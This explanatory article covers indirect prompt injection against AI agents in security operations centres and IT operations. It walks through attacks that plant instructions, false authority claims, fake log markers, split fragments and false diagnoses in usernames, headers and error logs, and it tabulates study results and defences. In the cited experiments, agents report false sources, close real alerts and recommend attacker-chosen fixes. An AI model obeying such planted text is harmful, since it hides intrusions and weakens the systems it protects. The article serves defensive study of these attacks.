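# Indirect Prompt Injection Against AI Security-Operations Agents: From Reading Alerts to Changing Firewalls and Endpoints

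## Alerts, responses and text written by attackers

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Many SOCs now give some of this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model searches logs, investigates alerts and writes up its findings. Attackers write much of what these agents read, because the record of an attack includes what the attacker sent. This makes the agents vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model reads while doing a task for someone else. A model that follows such instructions may misjudge an attack. If the agent, or anything that acts on its output, can also change firewall rules, DNS records (the entries that link internet names to addresses), user accounts or employees' computers, the instructions may also lead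 to harmful changes.

### A failed login, from log to agent

Suppose someone outside a company tries to log in to its server over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine. In the username field, they type a common account name followed by an instruction to whatever software will later summarise the log. They tell it to report that the attempt came from a computer in the payroll department and not to mention that the source was changed. The server refuses the login and logs the time, the source address and the attempted username, including the instruction. This example follows *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, an account by the security company LevelBlue of such attempts against SSH and Windows logins.

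A forwarding program copies the line, like any other, to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and raises alerts. The attacker keeps trying, and after, say, twenty failures in a minute, a SIEM rule raises an alert. An AI triage agent picks up the alert and queries the SIEM for the surrounding log lines. These include the planted text, meaning the attacker's words inside a log, alert, email or file that an agent will read.

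The first case is an agent that can only report. If the model ignores the attacker's sentence, the analyst on duty gets an accurate note. If it complies, the analyst gets an equally clear note reporting repeated failed logins from a payroll computer. Anyone who opened the raw log would see the true address a few characters away from the attacker's sentence, but the company bought the agent so that analysts would not have to open every log. The analyst spends an hour on the payroll computer while the attacker continues from somewhere else.

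In a second version of the example, the same agent has two more tools. One adds an address to the firewall's blocklist. The other isolates a computer from the network through the company's EDR (endpoint detection and response) software. EDR monitors endpoints such as laptops and servers and can act on them; XDR products extend this to other sources. With the same model and the same log line, the agent concludes that a payroll computer is attacking the server and isolates it. Payroll work stops while the real source stays unblocked. The attacker planted a false fact without mentioning firewalls or isolation. That was enough because the agent's ordinary job is to act on such facts. An attacker who guessed that the agent had these tools could also ask for the action outright.

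### Triage and response

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC works from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing asset, such as a login attempt. An incident, which is much rarer, is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system, or that breaks security law or policy.

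In triage, the analyst or agent decides whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tier of triage as a choice between closing the alert and escalating it to more senior staff. Analysts at large organisations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be compromises. In many of the rest, a detection rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern that had an innocent cause, which only local context can show. A triager can therefore seldom decide from the alert alone and has to read more logs, each of which may contain more text from outside.

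Response means changing a system to stop or undo an attack. Nelson and colleagues separate containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes what the attacker left behind, for instance by deleting malware or disabling a breached account. They advise organisations to consider automating some of this, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised endpoint to an isolated network. SOCs have long done so through SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) systems, which run coded versions of the team's playbooks (response steps written in advance). MITRE's handbook recommends a signed charter that gives the SOC authority to "enact change". A SOC therefore has powerful permissions before it uses any language model, and adding an agent raises the question of how the agent is connected to them.

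### How an agent works

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is explicit that the model "never runs anything on its own". What makes it an agent is a loop in the program around it:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
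3. The program, holding the necessary credentials, runs the tool.
4. The program adds the tool result to the text so far and sends the whole of it to the model again.

The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The accumulated text is the model's context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer's description of the company's coding agent, notes that a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls, each adding to the text that the model receives next. For the triage agent this means that a sentence fetched in the first log search is normally still in the context ten steps later, when the model chooses whether to isolate a computer. (Some agents condense a long history to save space, in which case the sentence, or its effect on the summary, may or may not survive.)

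The loop also limits the agent's direct actions to what its tools can do, so a model that describes a firewall change in detail still needs a tool to make it. This is useful to a security team because it can list the tools and the credentials they use, which it can't do for the model's dispositions.

### Evidence and instructions in one stream

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model might obey text in a data field such as a username. The model receives system instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens, the units into which software breaks text. Developers use tags to assign a role to each stretch of the stream. The model is supposed to answer text tagged as user, and to take text tagged as tool into account without obeying it. Ye and colleagues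 argue that models do not track these tags reliably and instead infer who is speaking from style, word choice and explicit claims about where the text came from, all of which an attacker can imitate. If so, a model can give a log entry that sounds like a colleague's request some of a colleague's authority, whatever tag surrounds it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that data cannot become a command. He finds nothing equivalent in a language model, which only predicts the next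 token from the text so far. Training models to favour real instructions, marking untrusted passages and scanning for suspicious phrases all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection.

These two diagnoses differ slightly. If the fault lies in how present models represent roles, better training might someday repair it. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies the true source of a text, which would resist unfamiliar attacks, from one that has only memorised familiar attacks. David C expects the confusion to remain and wants designers to limit the damage it can do. A team that has to deploy an agent this year does not need to settle the disagreement, because on either view it should assume that some planted text will get through.

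SOCs also can't withhold suspicious text from the model as freely as most users can. An assistant that summarises web pages could skip a strange passage and lose little, but in a security log that passage may be the evidence of an attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request carrying an intrusion attempt can also carry an instruction to overlook it, and that both reach the model as plain text. A filter that removes the field containing the instruction may therefore remove the trace of the attack.

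### The fields that outsiders fill

Usernames are the simplest case of attacker-written text, since a login service generally records the attempted name whether or not the account exists. The text can also be long. LevelBlue's researcher had read that Windows limited usernames to 20 characters, but when he submitted 120 characters each in the username and domain fields of a failed login, he found all 240 in the event log. He reported this to Microsoft, which judged that it did not need immediate servicing.

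Web servers record the URL a visitor requests and usually the User-Agent header, which identifies the visitor's browser. The visitor controls both, and the HTTP standard sets no maximum length for the header. A web application firewall (WAF), which filters out suspicious requests, also records the text of the requests it blocks. Ghostjacking, an attack that leads from a blocked web request to changed DNS records, depends on these records of blocked requests. DNS logs record the names that computers look up, and anyone who owns a domain can invent names under it. Email lets an attacker supply much more text, because a SOC investigating a suspected phishing message needs its headers and body.

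EDR software records the full command line that started each program, so whoever ran the program wrote that text too. To write to this field, an attacker must already have a foothold on the machine or have persuaded an employee to run something, whereas the other fields require no access. Error messages often require none either. Shah (2026) observes in *LogJack* that an application that fails on some input typically logs the error with the input included, so any ordinary user who can trigger an error can write to the log.

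Not all of this text reaches a model. Collection software may shorten long fields, rewrite fields in a standard format or drop them. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's 2026 poster at the DEF CON security conference, treats whether each field survives collection into a working SIEM as something to test separately from whether its text then steers an agent. A team would have to trace its own fields in the same way to know its exposure.

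### The write-access boundary

Write access is permission to change a system's state or policy. The write-access boundary separates operations that only return data from operations that make such changes. Searching the SIEM and looking up the owner of an address are read operations, while blocking the address, editing a DNS record, disabling an account and isolating a laptop are write operations. Planted text always enters as data the agent reads, and it can lead to a write operation in three ways.

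*The agent holds a write tool*, as in the second version of the failed-login example. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, says that manipulated prompts used to produce incorrect text and now produce incorrect actions. David C estimates the potential damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

*Something else acts on the agent's output.* The triage agent has no write tool, but a person, a playbook or another agent does, and relies on what the triage agent wrote. Velisaris, in *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, describes a playbook that quarantines a machine if it shows recognised malicious activity and is not a server. The playbook cannot start until the type of machine is known. IBM's agent system infers from the hostname and network location that the machine looks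 like a workstation, then either calls the EDR console itself or returns the case to the SOAR system. If it returns the case, the agent has changed nothing itself, but its inference triggers the quarantine, and an inference swayed by injected text would trigger it too. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised agent with few privileges sending a forged message, which an agent with more privileges accepts as legitimate and carries out. A human analyst who pastes a recommended firewall rule into the console also acts on the agent's output, but may stop to check it first.

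*The agent's read-only access is wider than its owners believe.* Read-only scoping means giving an agent credentials and tools that can retrieve data but cannot change anything. However, a tool with "search" in its name may run on a credential that also permits updates, or its query language may include commands that write data. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of authorisation in multi-agent systems, lists as threats both over-broad delegated authority and injected content that leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task. Tools from outside suppliers add to the uncertainty. Many arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents call outside tools and receive their results. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, which restricts what a command can touch, covers only the agent's own command-line tool, so tools from MCP servers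 have to enforce their own limits. A line in the prompt telling the agent to make no changes does not count as scoping, because the agent reads it alongside any planted instructions and may follow those instead.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an episode about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company stored its billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to access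 that file, but the operating system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's permission, which was valid.

A triage agent with a firewall tool is in the same position as the compiler. The firewall verifies the agent's credential and makes the change, but no step in the process checks who originated the change. When a playbook or a senior agent acts on a triage agent's report, that playbook or senior agent is the deputy, and an outsider can reach it through the triage agent.

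A known remedy for Hardy's problem is to require whoever names a file to also pass along the permission to use it, so that the customer's request could never have drawn on the compiler's rights. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that this kind of remedy does not carry over to them. He does pass on a rule that the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an exchange on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule suits an email assistant. But an agent that reads failed logins from the internet is processing text from anonymous strangers with no privileges, so under the rule it may change nothing. That is safe, but it rules out a response agent, whose purpose is to act on what strangers have done. Anyone who wants automated response has to weaken the rule, and the safety of the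 design depends on where they weaken it.

### Closing an alert, and the harms that follow

Closing an alert is hard to classify as a read-only action because it changes the state of a system. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a prototype triage agent with a control layer that enforces "read-only actions", but the agent's output for each alert is a decision to escalate or close it. Closing an alert removes it from the queue, whether the agent updates the record or another program does so based on the agent's output. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. An agent that can close alerts therefore has a small write permission over what the SOC will look at, even if it cannot change firewall rules.

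Planted text can produce a hidden attack by making the agent close a true alert, mark it harmless or leave the decisive detail out of a summary. It can also produce a misdirected investigation, in which analysts chase an innocent machine or an event that never happened. Pandey and Bhujang assume a model that cannot run commands or call tools, and point out that its output can still delay containment or mislead an analyst. Experiments with models that only label and summarise logs concern these two harms. A harmful action, such as blocking a legitimate address, changing a DNS record or isolating a server, requires one of the routes across the write-access boundary. Seymour's poster adds denial of analysis, where planted text stops an agent from reaching any conclusion. This belongs with the hidden attack, because an unassessed alert conceals an intrusion about as well as a wrongly closed one.

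The same injected text can cause different harms, depending on the agent's tools. In the failed-login example, the false payroll address misdirected the investigation when the agent could only report, and led to a harmful action when the agent had an isolation tool. Wrongly closing an alert can be worse than isolating a payroll machine, because nobody will call to report the closed alert. Payroll staff will call within minutes of losing their network connection, and the SOC can restore it.

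## Models that only label and summarise logs

In the first version of the failed-login example, the agent could only report. Researchers have tested several models this way, giving them logs to read but no tools, and counted how often an outsider's text changed the result. Pandey and Bhujang ran 48 versions of such a test on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Their attacker has no credentials and no access to the logging system, but he can send traffic to the defender's public services. He knows that a language model is used somewhere downstream, but not its exact prompt.

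### Four kinds of planted text, three tasks, four defences

For each version the researchers used 200 log entries, 120 of them recording attacks and 80 harmless. A program wrote the entries from templates, using the field names and attack scenarios of two public intrusion-detection datasets. The attacks included SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data smuggled out through DNS lookups. The researchers then added planted text to every malicious entry, in one randomly chosen field that an outsider could fill, and gave the model the entries one at a time. They tried four kinds of text:

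- *Direct override*: an order to ignore all previous instructions and call the entry benign.
- *False authority*: a note supposedly from a SOC administrator or team lead who has already approved the entry.
- *Imitated structure*: a copy of the markers that end a log, followed by what looks like a finished verdict.
- *Encoded-looking text*: an ordinary override with the name of an encoding scheme in front of it. Nothing in it is actually encoded, so it is a weak test of real obfuscation.

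The model either labelled the entry, summarised it, or recommended what to do about it. With no defence, the prompt only assigned the model a role, and the fields appeared as one run of plain text. *Field tagging* put each field between named tags and stated in the prompt that field values are untrusted data, not instructions. *Keyword filtering* kept the tags and also replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder before the model saw them. *Constrained output* kept the tags, left out the filter, and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of a few labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

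All the results are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model or agent did what the planted text was meant to make it do. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, or if it recommended taking no action or not escalating. When the model wrote a summary, the attack succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this.

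| Task and planted text | No defence | Field tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
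| Recommendation: direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, including encoded-looking text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Encoded-looking text never worked, so it appears only in the averages. Each percentage is based on 120 malicious entries, so the main results have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points.

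### Why false authority changed labels

Direct overrides produced no benign labels. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to developers training models to resist "ignore previous instructions", the best-known phrase in prompt injection. False authority got 82 of the 120 attacks labelled benign when there was no defence. The signs of the attack were still in the log entry, and the researchers think the model detected them but gave more weight to the supposed administrator's approval. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that models identify who is speaking partly by how a passage sounds.

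The model labelled every attack as something other than benign even when encoded-looking text or a direct override was attached, so these attacks must have been easy to recognise. An analyst's real queue is full of events that might be innocent, and these contain less evidence to contradict a false assurance.

### Summaries without a false label

With no defence, imitated structure changed only 17% of labels but corrupted 96% of summaries. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign label in any of those summaries, but the one they print does contain the word "benign", so they were presumably counting formal labels. In that example, the log entry held an obvious SQL injection followed by a fake end-of-log marker and a fake verdict, and the model described it as routine application traffic.

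The difference is probably because summarising leaves more to the model than labelling does. A labelling model has to answer one question, and an obvious attack signature answers it. A summarising model also has to select what to include and how firmly to state it. If it treats the fake marker as the real end of the evidence and the fake verdict as someone's conclusion, it can write a fluent summary that plays down the attack or omits it. Such a summary may contain no false statement for a checker to find. A monitoring program that looked only for attacks labelled benign would have missed nearly all of these failures.

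Summaries are one of the main things SOCs want from language models. An analyst can check a label against its log entry, but relies on a summary of a thousand entries to decide which ones to open.

### What the prompt-level defences did

Field tagging adds almost no overhead, and it cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%. It had no effect on attacks that imitated structure in the same task, and those attacks still corrupted three-quarters of summaries even with tagging. Tags are text, so an attacker can write something that looks like a closing tag.

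Keyword filtering worked best against imitated structure, reducing corrupted summaries from 75% to 27%. Fake markers and verdicts tend to use stock wording, which a filter can match. False claims of authority can be worded in any way, and the filter gave no clear improvement over tags alone against them, except possibly in summaries, where the gain was about the size of the margin of error. The filter also seems to have made direct overrides more effective against summaries, with corrupted summaries rising from 5% to 15%. It may have removed the phrase that models have learned to treat as suspicious and left the rest of the request in place.

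Constrained output had the lowest average, but false authority changed more than twice as many labels under it as under tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a fixed format comes too late, because the model has already read the claim, and that a choice between two answers pushes an uncertain model towards the harmless one. But their method permits three labels, including "suspicious", so the second explanation may not apply. For summaries, the fixed format prevented free writing, but the model could still choose a harmless-sounding template.

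The researchers never combined the filter with constrained output, so the fall in the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% does not show what all the defences achieve together. The averages also include two kinds of planted text that rarely or never worked, which an attacker could avoid. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average was about half with no defence and just under a quarter with constrained output.

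### A simulator that learned from old attacks

Pandey and Bhujang also built a stand-in for the model, a program that other teams could run without paying for model calls. It decides each case by a repeatable pseudo-random draw, with success rates based on published research. They compared its predictions with the real model's results in all 48 versions.

The simulator predicted success rates poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, and the average error was between 22 and 30 percentage points. The simulator did worst on direct overrides, predicting that they would suppress 92% of attacks when there was no defence, but they suppressed none. Direct overrides had worked on the models in the older research, but developers had since trained models to resist these well-known attacks. For imitated structure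 in undefended summaries, the simulator predicted a 95% success rate and the actual rate was 96%, but it underestimated how often these attacks would still succeed against the defences.

The same caution applies to the gpt-4o-mini results. They come from one model, small and old by late 2026, reading synthetic logs that were not shortened or rewritten as real logs are during collection. A SOC should not expect the same 68% or 96% from its current model. The pattern of which methods work against which tasks may hold longer than the percentages, and later experiments give some support to this.

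### LogInject and planted text in pieces

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report much higher rates. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (20%) are adversarial. They tested three production models against attacks meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Under baseline conditions, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

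Part of the gap between 83.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% comes from what goes into each average. Pandey and Bhujang's includes two methods that nearly always failed, though their best method against summaries succeeded more often than any in LogInject. The attackers' aims also differed. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker always wanted the model to overlook an attack that was plainly visible in the same log entry. Causing a false alarm or inserting chosen words into the output may be easier, because nothing in the log contradicts the attacker. The models were different too, so the two averages measure different things, and neither gives a general rate for log analysis.

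LogInject also covers a method that Pandey and Bhujang's design could not test, which Karanjai and colleagues call context stitching. The attacker splits the planted text across several log entries. A filter that checks entries one at a time gets only harmless fragments, but a model that receives the entries together can combine them. This method succeeded 76.4% of the time. The agents described earlier keep the results of every search in their context, so a filter for them would have to check everything the model is about to read, including results from earlier searches, and not just each new entry.

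A combination of input filtering, a more defensive prompt and output checks reduced the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. How useful that remaining rate is to an attacker depends on his aim. Someone who wants to send analysts after the wrong machine needs only one convincing report, and he can keep trying because failed logins take almost no effort. Someone who wants to stay hidden is worse off, because every attempt adds another log entry and a single alert that reaches an analyst may expose him.

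### How many entries the model sees

A log summariser often sees only the entries that a search component picks out as most relevant to the analyst's question. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this setup in 2,250 runs with five small open models. The attacker planted text in the User-Agent field so that the summary would tell analysts to email him for help with the incident. The attack worked in 16.1% of runs overall.

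Results varied widely around that figure. When the log had ten entries, one of them planted, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 50 entries, the planted entry still reached the model in every run, but the attack never succeeded. With 100 entries, the search component never retrieved the planted entry, so those runs don't show whether the model would have resisted it. Repeating the planted entry made it easier to find but less effective, cutting the success rate with ten entries to 13.6%. The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the model may have treated the repeated text as noise.

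The large logs are no reason for comfort, because a triage agent deliberately narrows its searches to entries such as the twenty failed logins behind an alert or the last few requests from one address. An attacker wrote many of those entries, so good searching tends to create the conditions in which planted text did best.

What reaches the model depends on the collection of each field into a SIEM as well as on the later search. Seymour's DEF CON poster covers collection, but its abstract doesn't name the fields or the agents tested and gives no success rates.

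### Cover stories in place of instructions

Newer models mostly ignore fixed orders hidden in logs, but a false explanation can still mislead them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated company. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. The prompt instructed it to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed.

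Fixed instructions, including direct overrides and a fake tool call, made flash-lite close one case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model play an attacker that could write a plausible explanation into the fields under its control, see the verdict and try again. The successful texts contained no instructions. One described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair, and another put a ticket number in the justification field. Of the cases that flash-lite had not closed by itself, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% on the first attempt and did not rise over three more attempts.

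The 56% figure assumes the attacker can see the SOC's verdicts, which an outsider would rarely be able to do. The first-attempt figures don't depend on feedback, but they come from only 27 cases for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4. They also show a limit of field tagging that better training against injected commands would not remove. A prompt can instruct a model not to obey a log field, but the model still has to weigh the field's contents to do its job. To reject a false ticket number, the model needs a way to look up the ticket in a system the attacker cannot write to.

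Tests on malware files gave similar results. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that direct overrides inside a file changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct verdicts to benign, while a false account of the file's purpose changed 30. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated a file benign, but they rated many as less than malicious, including some they had rated that way before the attack. In a repeat of the test, a prompt warning Gemini to verify any claims in a file about the file itself cut the benign verdicts from 29 to 15. Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should check such claims, for instance by validating a digital signature, and pass the result to the model separately from the file's text.

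In Canale's tests, the models also missed attacks when no attacker was trying to influence them. Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases in the cover-story test with no added text, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28. In a larger comparison, the models removed about 90% of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but they also removed between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected. A SOC that measures only how many alerts its model closes would count these missed attacks as time saved.

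### Responses that depend on the verdict

No model in these experiments could block an address or isolate a computer. Read-only access prevents that kind of harm, but any response still depends on somebody's account of what happened. In LevelBlue's test with a failed Windows login, the planted instructions were only to report a false computer name and address. The model reported both, then added its own recommendations, which were sensible given the false details. They included reviewing the false address for known malicious activity and checking whether the administrator account was normally used from that workstation.

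Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON poster from Microsoft, describes a triage agent tested by altering one piece of evidence at a time. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent, so an analyst who reads that reasoning may not notice anything wrong. Wilson recommends that SOCs set up monitoring for silently closed alerts before monitoring for needless escalations. Shipped products have had related problems. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes planted log text that could put a phishing link into a summary.

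When the model wrongly closes an alert, it also prevents a response, because the alert never reaches containment. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment based on the model's verdicts stopped 17 attacks, compared with 32 when a person reviewed every alert. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes instead of 28.7 and needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76, but two of its 16 actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack.

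The best protection in that study came from rules outside the model. Ordinary software scored each alert's risk and sent alerts scoring 0.9 or above, along with certain rare and severe signals, to analysts without calling the model. The model could close the rest only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Under these rules, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached an analyst whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, though it missed four in a second set of simulations. An attacker using cover stories tried to hide seven attacks and hid none. Two alerts were closed, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks is a small sample, and the result depends on the SOC having several independent records of the same intrusion.

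Pandey and Bhujang propose a similar limit on the model's advice. The model would have to cite the fields that support any benign judgement, and it could not recommend inaction unless software could check the evidence. Both ideas help prevent attacks from being overlooked, but they do much less to protect the payroll computer in the failed-login example. That alert was never in danger of being closed, and a rule that sends it promptly to an analyst or a playbook also sends the false address along with it.

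## IT operations agents given false diagnoses in error logs

Many software companies sell AI agents that repair IT systems. When an online shop stops working, such an agent reads the logs to find the cause, works out a fix, and either carries it out or passes it to someone who will. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can mislead these agents by getting a false cause and a harmful fix written into error logs. In 162 of the paper's 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's fix.

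These agents handle system faults rather than intrusions, a field the industry calls AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said his team chose these agents because they have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change how a network routes traffic.

A response agent in a SOC would follow the same path from alert to logs to repair, and its logs would contain the same kinds of text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to SOCs, though they did not test it on one. A security agent might have an advantage because its job is to suspect a person behind the errors, while an agent that repairs faults starts by assuming that something has broken.

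### How an error becomes a repair

Earlier research on how to mislead automated network defences assumed an attacker who had already broken in and could alter records. Here the attacker can only use the public website, like any other visitor. He doesn't know which model the company uses, what the application records in its logs, or whether a person reviews the agent's proposals.

The attacker gets text into the logs by causing errors. Pasquini and colleagues automated this step in a tool called AIOpsDoom. One part browses the site and lists the places that accept input. The other sends faulty requests, such as requests for pages or users that do not exist, with the planted text in the fields a visitor controls. The attacker can't see which requests reach the logs, so the tool tries them all. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records, in logs or other telemetry, that contained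 the attacker's text.

The same errors can also cause the agent to read the logs. In the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert, which started the agent. If a company has no such alert, the attacker may be able to report a fault through a support ticket, or can wait for an agent that inspects the system on a schedule.

By this point the agent has real errors to explain, and its evidence includes a false diagnosis and a suggested fix. An agent that accepts the diagnosis will recommend the fix or apply it, depending on its permissions. The fix weakens the system, perhaps by installing a program with a known vulnerability, which the attacker later exploits.

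### The outdated web server

In the paper's worked example, an agent running on GPT-4o looked after the social network. In the planted text, the attacker blamed the errors on a web server too old to support the site's current encryption and proposed upgrading it from an additional software source, which he would control. He submitted this text as the name of a user he wanted to follow. No such user existed, so the server logged the failure, with the whole text in place of the name.

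The agent began with network and memory measurements, then fetched the web server's logs with its fifth query. A log entry about an unregistered user contained unrelated advice on encryption, which the agent adopted. In its report, the agent blamed an outdated server that lacked the necessary support and recommended adding the attacker's software source and upgrading.

The diagnosis did not fit the errors. Most were 404s, which a working web server sends when a page does not exist. A browser that failed to set up an encrypted connection would never receive one. The logs also showed the real cause, a burst of requests for addresses that had never existed. An engineer who thought it through would probably reject the diagnosis.

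### A wrong answer to the right question

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the intended job. Pasquini's example in the CyberWire interview is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for each bit of dust it collects, so it drops dust on the floor and collects it again. The robot exploits a flaw already in its reward, whereas in the adversarial version the attacker creates the shortcut by planting an easy answer, so the agent can finish its task without working through the rest of the telemetry.

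The name is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The experiments show that agents accepted the planted answer, but not that they were looking for a shortcut. They may have accepted the log entry simply because it explained the errors they were diagnosing.

A false diagnosis planted in an error log helps the agent complete its task, but with a wrong answer, whereas an open command tells the agent to abandon the task.

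To compare the false diagnosis with ordinary prompt injections, Pasquini and colleagues kept the harmful fix but replaced the diagnosis with ten standard injection openings, including direct overrides and appeals to a fictional setting. They tested these on the social network with GPT-4o and the simpler of their two agents, where the false diagnosis had worked in all 15 trials. None of the ordinary injections worked. The agent recognised the traffic as malicious in 53.6% of the runs, and in one report printed in the paper it recommended limiting requests from suspicious addresses and reviewing the firewall rules. It ignored the text in 42.9% of the runs and ran out of steps in the rest.

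Canale's cover stories also contained no orders, but they persuaded a model to do nothing, whereas a false diagnosis comes with a repair attached.

### Results from 180 trials

The researchers took their agents and applications from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test suite for IT operations agents. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The Flash agent also has a component that supervises its workflow, and it can draw on past failures. Each agent had up to 35 steps to read telemetry, run commands and submit a solution. The researchers ran each agent with GPT-4o and with GPT-4.1 on three applications that had no real fault.

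The attacker wanted the agent's fix to add a malicious software source, revert a program to a version with known security holes, or weaken a setting, such as by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's solution matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

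| What varied | Setting | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| | Online shop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| | Hotel booking site | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| | Flash | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| Harmful fix | Older, vulnerable version | 56 of 60 | 93% |
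| | Malicious software source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| | Weaker setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| All trials | | 162 of 180 | 90% |

The application made the most difference. The hotel site recorded outsiders' text only as part of requested URLs, where standard encoding replaces spaces and many punctuation marks with codes. This badly garbled the text, but the attack still worked four times in five. The online shop seldom recorded outsiders' text. AIOpsDoom produced 5.5 tainted records per hundred requests there, compared with about 75 on the social network in the same trials, but its success rate was only five percentage points lower. An application that logs little outside text is not much safer, because the agent may need to read only one tainted record.

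GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, which Pasquini and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are safer. But most of the gap comes from the hotel site, where the attack succeeded in 21 of 30 trials with GPT-4.1 and 28 of 30 with GPT-4o. On the other two applications combined, it succeeded in 55 of 60 trials with GPT-4.1 and 58 of 60 with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 may have been better at dismissing garbled text but only slightly better at doubting readable false claims. It also worked more slowly on the hotel site, averaging about 29 steps for two of the three fixes with the Flash agent, and the researchers counted a run that reached the limit without a solution as a failed attack.

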